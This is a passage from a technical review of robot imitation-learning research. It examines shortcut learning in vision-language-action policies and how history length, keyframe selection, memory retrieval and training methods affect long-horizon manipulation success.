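| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 77.1 | 37.2 | 59.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 70.4 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
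| UniVLA | 95.2 | 34.3 | 50.3 | 4.3 |

The second column of results averages two kinds of change. For five of the ten policies, including π0, extra objects on the table made little difference, but moving the target caused a large drop. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned where the targets usually were. This averaging is probably one reason why π0 scored 70% here and zero in *LIBERO-PRO*, and the size of the displacements may be another.

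π0 did even worse when the arm started in a different pose and every object stayed in place. Memorised object positions alone can't explain that, because those positions were still correct. Memorised movements could, since a recorded movement may lead to the wrong place from a new start, but the policy might also simply handle unfamiliar arm poses badly.

In training, the arrangement of objects was enough to identify the task, so policies could also ignore the instruction. On the tasks that differ in which object to pick up, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to go for the original object.

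Newer results on *LIBERO-Plus* are much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists success rates for π0.5 of 85.7% with objects moved or added and 77.5% with a changed starting pose. The paper's own policy reached 87.8% across all seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for another policy, ABot-M0, on all 10,030 variants without extra training, compared with 96.8% on the original tasks. Policies with little or no history therefore need not fail under these changes. But these results do not show that the newer policies could cope with the larger displacements in *LIBERO-PRO*.

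### Remedies for visual shortcuts

In *CofactVLA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen the instruction's influence. Their policy, built on π0.5, predicts each movement twice, once with the instruction ($v_c$) and once without it ($v_u$). It then isolates the part of the first prediction that is perpendicular to the second and adds it again with weight $\gamma$:

$$v = v_c + \gamma\left(v_c - \frac{\langle v_c, v_u\rangle}{\|v_u\|^2}\,v_u\right)$$

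If the policy predicts a movement of (1, 0) from the image alone and (1, 0.5) from the image and instruction together, then the paper's setting of $\gamma = 2$ gives (1, 1.5). The formula triples the change due to the instruction and leaves the prediction from the image unchanged. A separate step removes some visual information inside the network.

On a real arm with about 100 demonstrations per task, π0.5 succeeded in 71.0% of trials in the familiar setting and 23.5% in altered ones, such as on a checkered surface. The new method succeeded in 90.8% and 75.8%. Its score of 69.1% on *LIBERO-Plus* is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compare it with 53.6% for π0, but *ΔWAM* lists π0.5, the model they started from, at 85.7%. Differences in training could explain part of this gap. The method is also poorly suited to the problem of memorised positions, because an instruction to pick up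 the salad dressing is the same wherever the bottle stands.

In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead train the policy to attend to the robot and the objects relevant to the task. A separate network, trained on human annotations, marks these regions in the image. Fine-tuning adds a penalty that grows as the policy's attention departs from the marked regions. The policy doesn't need the marks when it runs.

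They tested π0.5 on five real tasks with 300 demonstrations each. The remedy raised average success from 27% to 53% in scenes with distractors, such as spare furniture parts, and from 60% to 69% in the familiar scenes. The drop from 60% to 27% without the remedy suggests that robots tolerate extra objects less well than *LIBERO-Plus* implies, at least when those objects resemble the ones they need. Nearly all of the tests added objects without moving the target. A policy can learn to attend to a cup that always stood in the same place without learning how its actions should change when the cup moves.

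A third method addresses viewpoint and background. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* trains the policy to predict a summary of the coming frames that leaves out such visual details. In Xing and colleagues' swapped-viewpoint test, success rose from 0 to 58%, and the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05. When the policy predicted an ordinary summary of the coming frames, success stayed at zero. According to the paper, the method does not cover biases in how objects are laid out.

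### What a history adds to placement cues

The baseline policy in that last test saw only the current image and still took the shortcut. A policy can therefore learn to rely on viewpoint or placement without any history. None of these experiments varied the length of the history, so they do not measure how much worse a history would make this reliance.

A history adds outdated object positions, as well as past movements and more coincidences. If someone moves a cup, the first frame afterwards shows its new position, but the other 15 frames of a 16-frame history still show the old one.

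The toy car example shows why this could matter for a policy that replays its recordings. If the policy matches only the current frame, a car that has just lost its roof looks most like the recorded moment before the roof was fitted, and replaying the actions from that moment would refit it. If the policy matches a long history, no recording matches well, because none shows the roof-fitting motion followed by a car without a roof. The closest match could be the moment before fitting, when the car also had no roof, or the moment after, when the robot had just made the same motion. In the second case, the robot would continue the assembly without the roof.

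## Probes and robot trials of policies given long histories

Mark and colleagues compared policies with and without past frames on tasks that need memory, and examined what the networks had learned about a task's progress. They concluded that policies with long histories fail mainly because demonstrations cover too few of the histories a robot encounters in use. The conference version of their work, *Long-Context Robot Imitation Learning by Focusing on Key History Frames* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), gives the same main figures.

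### Counting lemons and entering passwords

Three of the tasks were simulated. In one, the robot must put exactly two lemons in a bowl and then press a button. Each lemon vanishes when it touches the bowl, and the table starts with six to ten lemons, so a single image never shows how many the robot has added. In another, the robot enters the password 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change every run. After pressing a 1, it may have to press 1, 2 or 3 next, depending on what it pressed earlier. In the third, the policy receives a different four-digit password each time. At least one digit repeats, so the robot has to remember how far it has got.

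The researchers collected 600 to 900 demonstrations per task and trained diffusion policies that predicted 50 actions at a time. One policy received only the current frame. Another used naive history conditioning, with four or five past frames spaced 1 to 2.6 seconds apart. A third, the "oracle", received the current frame and the true task progress, such as the number of lemons already in the bowl. Naive history conditioning did much worse than the oracle, though it did not collapse as it had for Torne and colleagues. Both policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the gap must come from how the history-conditioned policy handled its history.

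The password scores measure the share of digits entered correctly, not the share of complete passwords. Four of the seven digits in 1112134 are 1s, so a policy that pressed 1 seven times would score 57%. The policy with naive history conditioning scored 55.5%, so its score alone does not show whether it was keeping track of its progress.

### Reading progress from the features

Mark and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal features as input, to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed so far, from zero to six. According to their project page, training the probe did not alter the policy.

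The probe was accurate on demonstrations that the policy had not seen in training. On the policy's own rollouts, the probe's error was 2.9 times as high when the policy predicted chunks of 50 actions, and 7.2 times as high when it predicted chunks of ten. These ratios understate the difference between the two policies. For the 50-action policy, the probe's accuracy on rollouts was apparently 86%, so its error rose from about 5% to 14%. For the ten-action policy, accuracy was close to chance, about 14% with seven possible answers, so the error must have risen from roughly 12% to 86%.

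Shorter chunks also sharply lowered the score of the policy with a history but hardly affected the oracle. Even when it carried out only ten actions before replanning, a policy trained on 50-action chunks did much better than one trained on 10-action chunks. Long chunks must therefore improve what the policy learns from its history, as well as reduce the number of decisions it makes.

The probe results are weaker evidence about the cause of the failures. Each probe was tested on its own policy's rollouts, and a policy that makes more mistakes produces more unusual histories. Poor control could therefore have caused some of the probe's errors. Testing both networks on the same rollouts would help show whether it did.

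A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information is missing. In demonstrations, the number of presses rises steadily with time, so a probe can learn to read elapsed time instead and then fail when the robot hesitates, even though the features might still contain the right count. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) guards against this reliance on time by comparing moments from the same task and time step. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) also trains probes on shuffled labels to show how much a probe can fit without any real information. Even an accurate probe would not show that the policy acts on the information, and *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examines this question in pretrained robot policies.

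### An auxiliary loss that made things worse

To help the policy keep track of its progress, Mark and colleagues added a training loss for predicting the true number of presses. The policy's features then gave a more accurate count on held-out demonstrations, but accuracy on rollouts fell from 86% to 18%, and the password score fell from 55.5% to 19.0%.

Mark and colleagues argue that no auxiliary loss could target more useful information than this one. Because it still failed, they infer that the training objective is not the bottleneck. They think the demonstrations contain too little corrective behaviour, so a feature that tracks progress in them can stop working as soon as the robot makes a mistake. This is plausible because, if the demonstrators pressed buttons at a regular pace, a feature that measures time would reduce the loss as much as one that counts presses, but only the count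 would still be right after the robot missed a button.

However, the loss may have been a poor one for other reasons. The paper's main text says the loss was applied to the visual encoder, but a caption says it was applied to the history encoder. The visual encoder processes each frame separately, and a single frame does not show how many buttons the robot has pressed. A loss applied there would encourage the encoder to guess from incidental details. The paper reports this experiment for only one task and gives no results for weaker versions of the loss.

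The drop to 19% is also larger than losing count alone would explain. A policy that could not track its progress could still average 39% by pressing each digit as often as it occurs in the password. The trained policy must have misjudged its progress in a consistent direction, become worse at hitting the buttons, or both.

In *Workspace Models*, Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an auxiliary loss to train a history encoder to reconstruct small patches of past and present images. Vision-language models, which are pretrained networks that can answer questions about images, had marked these patches as important. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a diffusion policy on its output. These policies succeeded 94% of the time on average across three simulated tasks. When only the target of the loss was changed, so that the encoder reconstructed features of the whole image, the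 average dropped to 64%, and success on a task that involved counting five cubes fell from 92% to zero. The demonstrations were the same, so a difference in coverage cannot explain the drop. Dashora and colleagues suspect that the whole-image target lost the fine detail needed to pick up cubes in random places.

Mark and colleagues' result shows that learning to predict progress in demonstrations can hurt a policy's performance, but it does not establish that the demonstrations' coverage is what limits the policy. They could test this by adding demonstrations of missed buttons and corrections while keeping the same loss. If they are right about coverage, the loss should then improve performance.

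### Trials on a real robot

Mark and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot on four tasks, with 200 to 250 demonstrations each. Besides the marshmallow and drawer tasks, the robot had to swap the mug in a coffee machine for another, and take apart a stack of three coloured pieces and rebuild it in the original order. The table gives the results in percent. "Keyframes" is their method, Big Picture Policies, which shows the policy only a few selected past moments.

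| Policy | Drawer search | Marshmallows | Mug replacement | Stacking puzzle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frame | 11.1 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Naive history | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| Past-token prediction | 0.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| Keyframes | 33.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

The puzzle scores include partial credit for each correctly placed piece. Only two of 18 runs succeeded completely with keyframes, two with past-token prediction and none with the other methods. Counting only complete successes lowers the averages to 12.8%, 7.5%, 21.5% and 42.4%, in the table's order. The ranking stays the same, and the keyframe policies' relative lead grows. There were few trials, though. In the drawer search, the keyframe policy found and delivered the key in six of 18 runs, and the current-frame policy did so in two.

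Without history, the robot opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly, or pressed the button after one handful of marshmallows. With naive history conditioning, it often missed grasps, stalled after opening a drawer or dropped objects in the wrong place. On the marshmallow task, it sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or tried to grasp again after succeeding. Mark and colleagues interpret this as the policy replaying recorded sequences regardless of what the cameras show.

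Replay would explain both errors, but so would a policy that cannot tell whether its gripper is full. The researchers did not count the errors or compare the movements with individual recordings, as He and colleagues did in the cup experiment. The marshmallow demonstrations included some failed grasps followed by new attempts, yet the policy still failed in 75% of trials, which suggests that a few examples of recovery are not enough.

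Policies naively conditioned on history did worse than policies given only the current frame on two of the four real tasks, although they had avoided severe failure in simulation. Mark and colleagues suggest that real recordings contain more spurious features, such as background changes and sensor noise. The simulated policies also had about three times as many demonstrations, which could explain the difference equally well. The network may matter too, since Mark and colleagues used a diffusion transformer throughout. Agarwal and colleagues found that one such network often failed with long histories in simulation, but it did about as well as other designs on their own, more successful version of the marshmallow task.

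### When predicting past actions helps

The trials also re-tested past-token prediction. It greatly improved on naive history conditioning in the mug and puzzle tasks but helped little or not at all in the other two. Mark and colleagues attribute the difference to what the past actions reveal. In the puzzle, they show which pieces the robot has moved. In the drawer search, the robot pulls its arm back the same way whether it has found an empty drawer or failed to grasp the handle, so the movement does not distinguish the two.

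In simulation, past-token prediction did worse than naive history conditioning on the lemon task. Mark and colleagues think predicting past actions encouraged the policy to memorise which lemons the demonstrators had picked. But their explanation fits the password tasks less well. In those tasks, past arm movements show which buttons the robot has pressed, yet past-token prediction did only about as well as naive history conditioning.

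The re-test also left out part of the original method. Torne and colleagues had frozen the image encoder after training it on short histories, while Mark and colleagues trained it on all the frames. In a separate password experiment without past-token prediction, freezing the encoder lowered the score from 55.5% to 43.5%. But Agarwal and colleagues found that past-token prediction generally worked better with a frozen encoder, except in their block-returning task. The real-robot results may therefore understate how well the full method works. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) found that a history of 120 steps hurt performance on tasks that need no memory, and that past-token prediction did not prevent this.

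### Showing the policy only key moments

Big Picture Policies reduce the number of different histories that a policy can receive. For each task, the researchers wrote a yes-or-no question about an important event, such as whether the robot had just picked up a mug. Once a second, a vision-language model answers it from the current and previous wrist-camera images. If $\phi(o_t)$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the selected keyframes are

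$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t)=1 \text{ and } \phi(o_{t-1})=0\}.$$

Each run of "yes" answers therefore produces one keyframe. The policy receives these keyframes and the current image. If a robot misses the sugar twice before adding a spoonful to the coffee, its keyframes should look much like those of a robot that succeeded on the first try, although their full histories differ.

The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the researchers hid any keyframe from the last three seconds to teach the policy to act without it. The delay still caused failures in the mug task when the robot had to decide soon after a grasp.

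Other failures came from missing demonstrations or false detections. The robot sometimes dropped the key inside a drawer, which had never happened in training. On the marshmallow task, the model sometimes counted a handful when the gripper opened empty, so the robot pressed the button too early. The question's wording makes this error more likely, because the model is asked whether the robot has dropped marshmallows but is then told to answer "yes" if the gripper has just opened above the bowl.

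Keyframes also would not show the robot what to do if someone removed the toy car's roof, because no ordinary demonstration pairs a keyframe of the robot fitting the roof with a current image of a roofless car.

In the mug task, the start of the run shows which mug the robot has to move. Giving the policy the first frame of each run instead of keyframes chosen by the model raised its success rate from 60% to 70%. A policy with naive history conditioning received more past frames and succeeded only 5% of the time. These results are good evidence that the choice of frames matters, but the task's memory requirement is unusually simple.

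As the number of mug demonstrations increased, up to 900, the policy with naive history conditioning first got worse, then improved until it matched the keyframe policy. Mark and colleagues attribute the initial decline to the greater variety of behaviour in the larger dataset. The extra recordings came from the same five operators doing the same task, so ordinary demonstrations were enough to close the gap. The exponential number of possible histories was therefore not a practical barrier in this task.

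Later experiments suggest that keyframes can create a coverage problem of their own. Dashora and colleagues tested a similar method on three simulated tasks and one real one. It succeeded 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.5% for their own history encoder. In two of the simulated tasks, all of the keyframe policy's failures were errors of control, such as choosing the right drawer but missing the handle. Training with perfectly timed keyframes also gave imperfect results, which improved when the researchers randomly shifted the keyframes by a moderate amount and worsened again when the shifts were too large. A policy can therefore come to depend on exact timing, even when every keyframe shows a relevant event.

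The detector is another weak point. *MomentMem* (2026) tested a similar method using the model GPT-6 Astra. The method found 69.5% of the important segments, while a detector trained on annotated recordings found 95.8%. It also marked about 4.2% of ordinary frames as keyframes, compared with 0.14% for the trained detector, so a long recording produced more false keyframes than real events. The test did not include running a robot with the selected frames.

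Selecting events can still work well. *UniMem* (Osterberg, Wang and Schwager, 2026) reports 93.4% success in simulation for a system that updates its memory at detected events, compared with 68.2% for frames taken at fixed intervals. The system also keeps a written memory, so the choice of frames may not explain the whole difference. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) passed the whole sampled history to a network already trained on video, which worked better than retrieving or compressing memories with the same network. Reducing the history is therefore not always necessary, at least for a policy with suitable pretraining.

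### Retrieving a few memories

With Big Picture Policies, a person has to specify which events matter. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control*, instead trained a policy to choose its own memories. Their system, HALO, stores image features and past actions every eight steps and can look back up to eight minutes. It gives each stored entry a score $s_i$ for its similarity to what the policy is looking for. It then keeps the set $\mathcal{I}_k$ of the $k$ highest-scoring entries and combines their contents $v_i$:

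$$c_t = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_k} e^{s_j}}\,v_i.$$

HALO applies attention to only the $k = 8$ highest-scoring memory entries. Ordinary attention applies the same formula to the whole memory, so many irrelevant entries can together outweigh a relevant one. Suppose the relevant entry among 768 has a score of 4 and the rest have a score of 0. It receives about 7% of the weight with ordinary attention and 89% when the policy keeps only eight entries. Keeping fewer entries limits irrelevant information, but it doesn't ensure that the policy scores the relevant entry highly.

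Shah and colleagues also trained the policy to answer questions about the past, such as where the olive oil bottle was in an earlier frame. The policy uses the same retrieval mechanism for answering and for acting, so learning to find an answer should also help it find information for its next movement. To create the training data, other models described each demonstration in words, wrote question-answer pairs from the description, and filtered out about a fifth of the pairs. This produced 20,000 to 30,000 pairs per task.

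The table gives success rates in percent on four simulated household tasks, each with 50 demonstrations. The tasks are part of ReMemBench, a set of memory tests from *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026).

| Task | Ordinary attention | Eight memories | Eight memories and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object seen earlier | 26 | 42 | 64 |
| Return an object to its container | 23 | 29 | 32 |
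| Store a given number of objects | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| Heat a stove for a set time | 27 | 37 | 40 |
| Average | 22 | 31 | 41 |

Training on questions added ten points on average, but more than half of that gain came from the object-fetching task. Many of the questions were about where an object was, which the policy needs to know for that task. A memory built from hand-written rules did slightly better than question training on fetching, at 68%, but averaged only 29% across all four tasks.

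HALO's auxiliary questions improved performance without any new demonstrations where the progress loss failed, perhaps because the questions covered many different details and not a single number. On the fetching task, the policy succeeded 64% of the time when it learned to answer and act together, but only 44% when it learned to answer first and then trained on actions alone, close to the 42% it reached without any questions.

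It is less clear that eight memories is best. In a separate comparison, success was 40% with four memories, 52% with eight, 48% with 12, 33% with 16 and 44% with 24. With 50 runs per setting, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so some of this variation is probably chance.

On real robots, HALO succeeded in 55% of trials across five tasks, compared with 36% for ordinary attention. Each method had 20 trials per task, so the average difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two methods differed in both how they retrieved information and which training questions they used, so the comparison cannot separate those effects. In one task, a person put some cups in a bag, as planned, and the robot had to add the rest. The person did not undo any of the robot's work.

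Shah and colleagues also looked for spurious features directly by mapping the regions in past images that most influenced the predicted action. Their method was based on Grad-CAM, which calculates how sensitive a network's output is to its internal image features. When the robot had to fetch the olive oil, HALO's map highlighted the bottle. The map for the policy with ordinary attention also highlighted a roll of tissue that was irrelevant to the task.

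These maps are weak evidence that the policy had learned a shortcut. They are selected examples, with no count of how often the tissue roll mattered. A highlighted region may affect the action only slightly, or may be a useful landmark for locating other objects. The policies also differed in how they retrieved memories, so the maps can't show that question training removed the reliance on the roll. Dashora and colleagues cite earlier research that found attention weights a poor guide to which inputs matter. Grad-CAM maps differ from attention weights, but they also need to be checked by changing the input. Shah and colleagues could have moved or erased the tissue roll in the stored images and measured how much the robot's next movement changed.

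## Experiments that vary dataset size and history length

If long histories hurt performance because demonstrations are scarce, adding demonstrations should reduce the harm. Testing this requires varying history length and the number of demonstrations together. Earlier studies mostly varied one or the other, and they disagreed about whether history helps.

### Earlier tests of history length

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu et al., 2021) compared policies that receive a single observation with recurrent policies, which keep a memory between steps. The recurrent policies cleared this memory every ten steps, or about twice a second. With camera images and 200 demonstrations from one skilled operator, recurrence raised the success rate from 62% to 82% on the square task, in which a robot fits a square nut over a rod, and from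 20% to 67% on tool hanging. Training on sequences of 30 or 50 steps did not significantly improve the results further.

On the square task, the recurrent policies also did better when trained on only 100 demonstrations, regardless of which pair of operators recorded them. So history is not always harmful when the dataset is small. However, half a second is a short history, and the recurrent policies also had a different network.

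However, in another test, Mandlekar and colleagues gave policies the gripper's velocity or extra joint readings on top of the exact object positions, and success fell by 49% to 88% of its original level. Velocity shows what the arm has just been doing, so it works like a very short history. The researchers suspect that the policies overfitted to unnecessary information.

Chi and colleagues found that longer histories harmed image-based diffusion policies. They also varied the number of demonstrations, but only to compare diffusion policies with recurrent ones, so their results don't show whether more data would have prevented the harm.

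Torne and colleagues varied the history from two frames to 16 for policies trained with past-token prediction. When the robot replanned after every action, success on the square task rose from 13% with two frames to 68% with four and 85% with 16. On their longer version of the task, which requires memory, success was 2% with two or four frames, 11% with eight and 81% with 16. Adding frames may not help much until the history is long enough to include what the policy has to remember.

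### Five tasks at three dataset sizes

Agarwal and colleagues varied both dataset size and history length, training nearly 200 diffusion policies. For each of five simulated tasks, they trained on the number of demonstrations a laboratory would typically collect, half that number and twice that number. Policies can do three of the tasks with one or two frames: lifting a cube, the square task and pushing a T-shaped block. The other two, described earlier, require the robot to return a pushed block or a gripped brick to the side it came from. They tested each policy in 200 trials.

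| Task | Demonstrations | Longest history, in frames | Effect of a long history with the fewest demonstrations | Effect with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | None | None |
| Square | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Lower success | No significant drop |
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Lower success | Smaller drop |
| Push-and-return | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Lower success | Higher success |
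| Grasp-and-return | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Higher success | Higher success |

With 24 demonstrations of push-and-return, policies with long histories did worse than those with short ones, even though only a long history shows where the block started. A policy that completed every push but guessed the block's starting side would succeed half the time. Adding 24 more demonstrations of the same kind was enough to reverse the effect, so that longer histories helped.

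The network in this comparison has 151 million parameters at every history length, so a larger network can't explain the drop, though it could in some other comparisons.

Agarwal and colleagues call their approach naive scaling, but it is not quite naive because they also train their policies to predict past actions, as the standard diffusion policy code does. Removing this extra objective made little difference with the fewest demonstrations, but with the usual number it made long-history policies worse on the square and push-and-return tasks.

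Agarwal and colleagues point out that a grasp tolerates errors, such as the off-centre grips mentioned earlier, which may explain why lifting and grasp-and-return needed so little data. A badly placed push, by contrast, can turn the block and make the next push harder. The comparison between the two return tasks is confounded, because a script generated the grasping demonstrations and a person steered the robot for the pushing ones. Scripted movements are more consistent and probably easier to learn from. But the lifting demonstrations came from a person, and long histories did no harm with only 25 of them.

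The researchers also mirrored their push-and-return recordings so that each side had matching demonstrations. This prevents a policy from exploiting differences in how the operator happened to push left and right.

Each result comes from a single training run, so any one comparison is unreliable. In Torne and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of one long-history diffusion policy had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across three runs. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance, because the harm appeared on three tasks and shrank with more data on each.

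The reported scores are also somewhat too high. Agarwal and colleagues saved up to 13 versions of each policy during training, tested them all and reported the best success rate. If all 13 versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would average about 56% with 200 trials per version. This raises scores for short and long histories alike, so it matters less for comparing them. But they noticed that long-history policies trained on little data tended to peak earlier in training. A laboratory that used the final version might therefore see more harm from long histories than these results suggest.

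### What goes wrong when demonstrations are scarce

To separate remembering from moving, Agarwal and colleagues scored the two return tasks in a second way. "Manipulation completion" means that the robot moves the object to the middle and then to either side, right or wrong. They then calculated

$$\text{contextual success} = \frac{\text{task success}}{\text{manipulation completion}},$$

which is the share of completed runs that ended on the correct side. If 60 of 200 runs are complete and 57 of those end on the correct side, contextual success is 95%, although the policy did the task only 28.5% of the time.

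Long-history policies had high contextual success even with 24 demonstrations of push-and-return. Their overall success was low because they seldom completed the pushes, and both overall success and manipulation completion rose with more data. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these policies fail mostly at manipulation, not at remembering. Torne and colleagues' long-history policies missed grasps on real robots, which fits this conclusion.

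The chance coincidences discussed earlier were probably not the main problem. A coincidental feature would most easily mislead a policy about which side to choose, but few of the completed runs ended on the wrong side.

However, contextual success leaves out every run that the robot did not complete. If a policy loses track of the stage it has reached and withdraws halfway through a push, the run counts as a manipulation failure, even though the policy's memory was at fault. Something similar happened in grasp-and-return, where indecision about the stage of the task spoiled the short-history policies' grasps. An unfamiliar history could cause the same problem in a long-history policy, and it would not show up in these scores.

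Agarwal and colleagues' other evidence is the conflict between prediction error and success mentioned earlier. In the square task with 50 demonstrations, longer histories reduced the error on both the training and held-out recordings. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as overfitting that makes covariate shift worse once the policy acts. Ordinary overfitting would raise the error on held-out recordings, so covariate shift fits the result better.

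The errors may not be comparable, though. A policy with two frames of history predicts 16 actions, only one of which the robot has already taken. With 20 frames it predicts 36, including 19 past ones, which are easier to predict because the images show what the arm did. If the average error is 0.01 for past actions and 0.05 for the rest, the overall average drops from 0.048 to 0.029, even though the policy is no better at choosing what to do next. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the larger share of past actions, if the held-out error covers the whole sequence as the training loss does.

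Held-out error can be a poor guide to task success even when history length stays the same. In one of Mandlekar and colleagues' tests on the square task, the best saved version of a policy succeeded 81% of the time, while the version with the lowest held-out error succeeded only 3% of the time. So when a policy predicts recorded actions well but performs the task badly, its history is not necessarily the cause.

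### How the network receives its history

Agarwal and colleagues compared three network designs on push-T, square and push-and-return. The most common design, a convolutional network with FiLM, joins the features of all the frames into one list and uses it to scale and shift values inside the network, so a longer history requires more parameters. The second design, which they recommend, is a similar convolutional network with cross-attention. It keeps the time steps separate, labels each with its position and learns how much weight to give each one. The third is a diffusion transformer, which also uses attention but has no convolutional network.

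The two convolutional designs, FiLM and cross-attention, did about equally well with short histories. With long histories and few demonstrations, cross-attention did better, but its lead shrank as the data grew. When Agarwal and colleagues gave the FiLM networks about as many parameters as the cross-attention network, the ranking with the fewest demonstrations did not change, so the number of parameters does not explain it. Chi and colleagues' convolutional policies mostly used FiLM too, which may partly explain why longer histories hurt them.

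The transformer often failed, and more data did not noticeably help. Agarwal and colleagues think this could explain why Torne and colleagues, who used the same type of network, found long histories so harmful. It can't be the whole explanation, because Torne and colleagues got the same transformer to do well with long histories by adding past-token prediction.

The transformer may also have needed different settings. Agarwal and colleagues added layers to it because the original did very badly on the tasks they had built. Chi and colleagues had found that extra layers sometimes made their transformer worse, and that the best training settings varied greatly between tasks. They also found that longer histories hurt their convolutional policies more than their transformers, the opposite of Agarwal and colleagues' ranking.

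### The marshmallow task with 92 frames

Agarwal and colleagues tested their policies on a real robot, using a version of the marshmallow task on which Mark and colleagues had reported 25% success for naive history conditioning with 250 demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 frames, all three of their network designs had high success rates over 20 trials. For this test they used the last saved version of each policy instead of the best one, so selection did not raise these scores.

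They caution that the two set-ups used different robots and cameras, and that a small platform of red blocks stood in for the button. The policies also sampled the past differently. Mark and colleagues' policy received four past frames spaced three seconds apart, so marshmallows could fall into the bowl between two of them. Agarwal and colleagues' policy received consecutive frames. The policy with far more history did better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every added frame makes failure more likely. But nobody has tried both sampling schemes on the same robot with the same demonstrations.

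The task also requires little precision, because a badly aimed grasp in a full bowl still tends to catch a marshmallow. But the transformer often grasped again unnecessarily and bumped into the bowl.

### Training on histories of different lengths

For small datasets, Agarwal and colleagues propose variable-history training. A single policy learns from histories of many lengths, as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of moments from the demonstrations.
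2. Draw a history length $m$ at random from the allowed lengths.
3. Give the policy only the last $m$ frames before each moment, and adjust it to predict the recorded actions better.
4. Repeat with a new batch and a new length.

At a moment $k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\| \pi_\theta(o_{k-m+1:k}) - a_{k-\min(m,P)+1:k+F} \right\|^2,$$

where $F$ is the number of future actions the policy predicts and $P$ limits how far back its predictions go. When the policy receives only a few frames, it has to rely mostly on the present scene. ChauffeurNet's designers did something similar when they hid the car's past positions in half of their training examples.

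The researchers tried two schedules for choosing the history length. In the first, 80% of training steps use the full history and the rest use a random shorter one. With histories of one to 20 frames, each shorter length would come up in about 1% of steps. The second schedule starts with only the shortest history, adds longer ones during the first half of training, and then follows the first schedule.

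With the fewest demonstrations, the method raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the strongest policy trained on a single long history, depending on the task. This was about as good as the best short-history policies, so on push-T and square the method removed the harm from a long history but got no benefit from it. With the usual number of demonstrations, it improved results on those two tasks and preserved them on push-and-return.

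Agarwal and colleagues recommend the gradual schedule with a small $P$ when data is too scarce for ordinary long-history training, and the other schedule with full past prediction when it is not. In grasp-and-return, the second combination worked best even with 12 demonstrations. Someone with a new task would not know which to pick without training and testing several policies. This casts doubt on their suggestion that laboratories can use the method without first testing whether they have enough data.

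### Why past-token prediction works

Torne and colleagues credited past-token prediction for their policies' success with long histories, and described freezing the image encoder only as a way to save time and memory. Agarwal and colleagues tested past-token prediction and encoder freezing separately, using their own cross-attention network.

Past-token prediction alone had no consistent benefit. Except on push-and-return, it generally worked better with a frozen encoder, both with the fewest demonstrations and with the usual number. Freezing therefore accounts for at least part of the gain. This may be because an encoder trained on short histories could not have learned details that are useful only for memorising long recordings.

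Mark and colleagues found the opposite on the password task, but their policies did not use past-token prediction, so both results could hold if each part needs the other. The task could also matter, because training an encoder on single frames does little to make it keep information that becomes useful only later.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested Torne and colleagues' method of choosing among several candidate sequences. It raised successes from 175 to 176 out of 200 on square, and from 188 to 190 on push-T. These policies had little room to improve, whereas Torne and colleagues had tested the method on harder tasks with less training.

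Variable-history training matched or outperformed past-token prediction with a frozen encoder. The comparison slightly favours Agarwal and colleagues' own method, because they reported whichever of its two schedules worked better.

### Whether policies lose track or lose control

Mark and colleagues argue that unfamiliar histories corrupt a policy's record of its progress. Agarwal and colleagues' policies seem to have retained the information they needed but failed to act on it. Both findings may be right, because the tasks differ in what the policy must remember. The correct side in push-and-return is fixed from the start, whatever mistakes the policy makes later. In the password task, the correct count changes with every press, so a policy that misses a button can easily count a press that never happened.

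Researchers could use a simulator to help decide between the explanations, because they can restart it from exactly the same state. They could stop the push-and-return policies trained on 24 demonstrations shortly before they usually fail, then run each policy twice from there, once with its own history and once with a smooth one. A demonstrator would have recorded the smooth history while steering the robot to the same state from the same starting side. If a policy succeeded only with the smooth history, the unfamiliar history would be the cause of the failure. If it failed with both, it would probably lack the skill to push the block from there.

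If a policy fails with its own history but succeeds with a smooth one, it may have lost track of its progress or simply become worse at moving. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by training further policies that also receive the correct side and the current stage as inputs. If these policies still failed with their own histories and succeeded with smooth ones, losing track of progress could not be the cause.

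Another test could vary the type of added data. One group of policies would get 24 more smooth demonstrations, and another would get 24 in which the operator fumbles and recovers. If poor coverage of histories is the main problem, as Mark and colleagues argue, the second group should improve more.

*Short-to-Long Distillation* gives some support to this prediction. It uses a short-history policy to generate training data for a long-history one, and adds noise while the short-history policy acts so that the data covers more varied histories. With 1,000 generated sequences, the long-history policies matched the short-history ones in static settings and beat them by up to 40% in environments with random variation. The method also cleans up the actions that the long-history policy learns from, so the varied histories may not account for all of the improvement.

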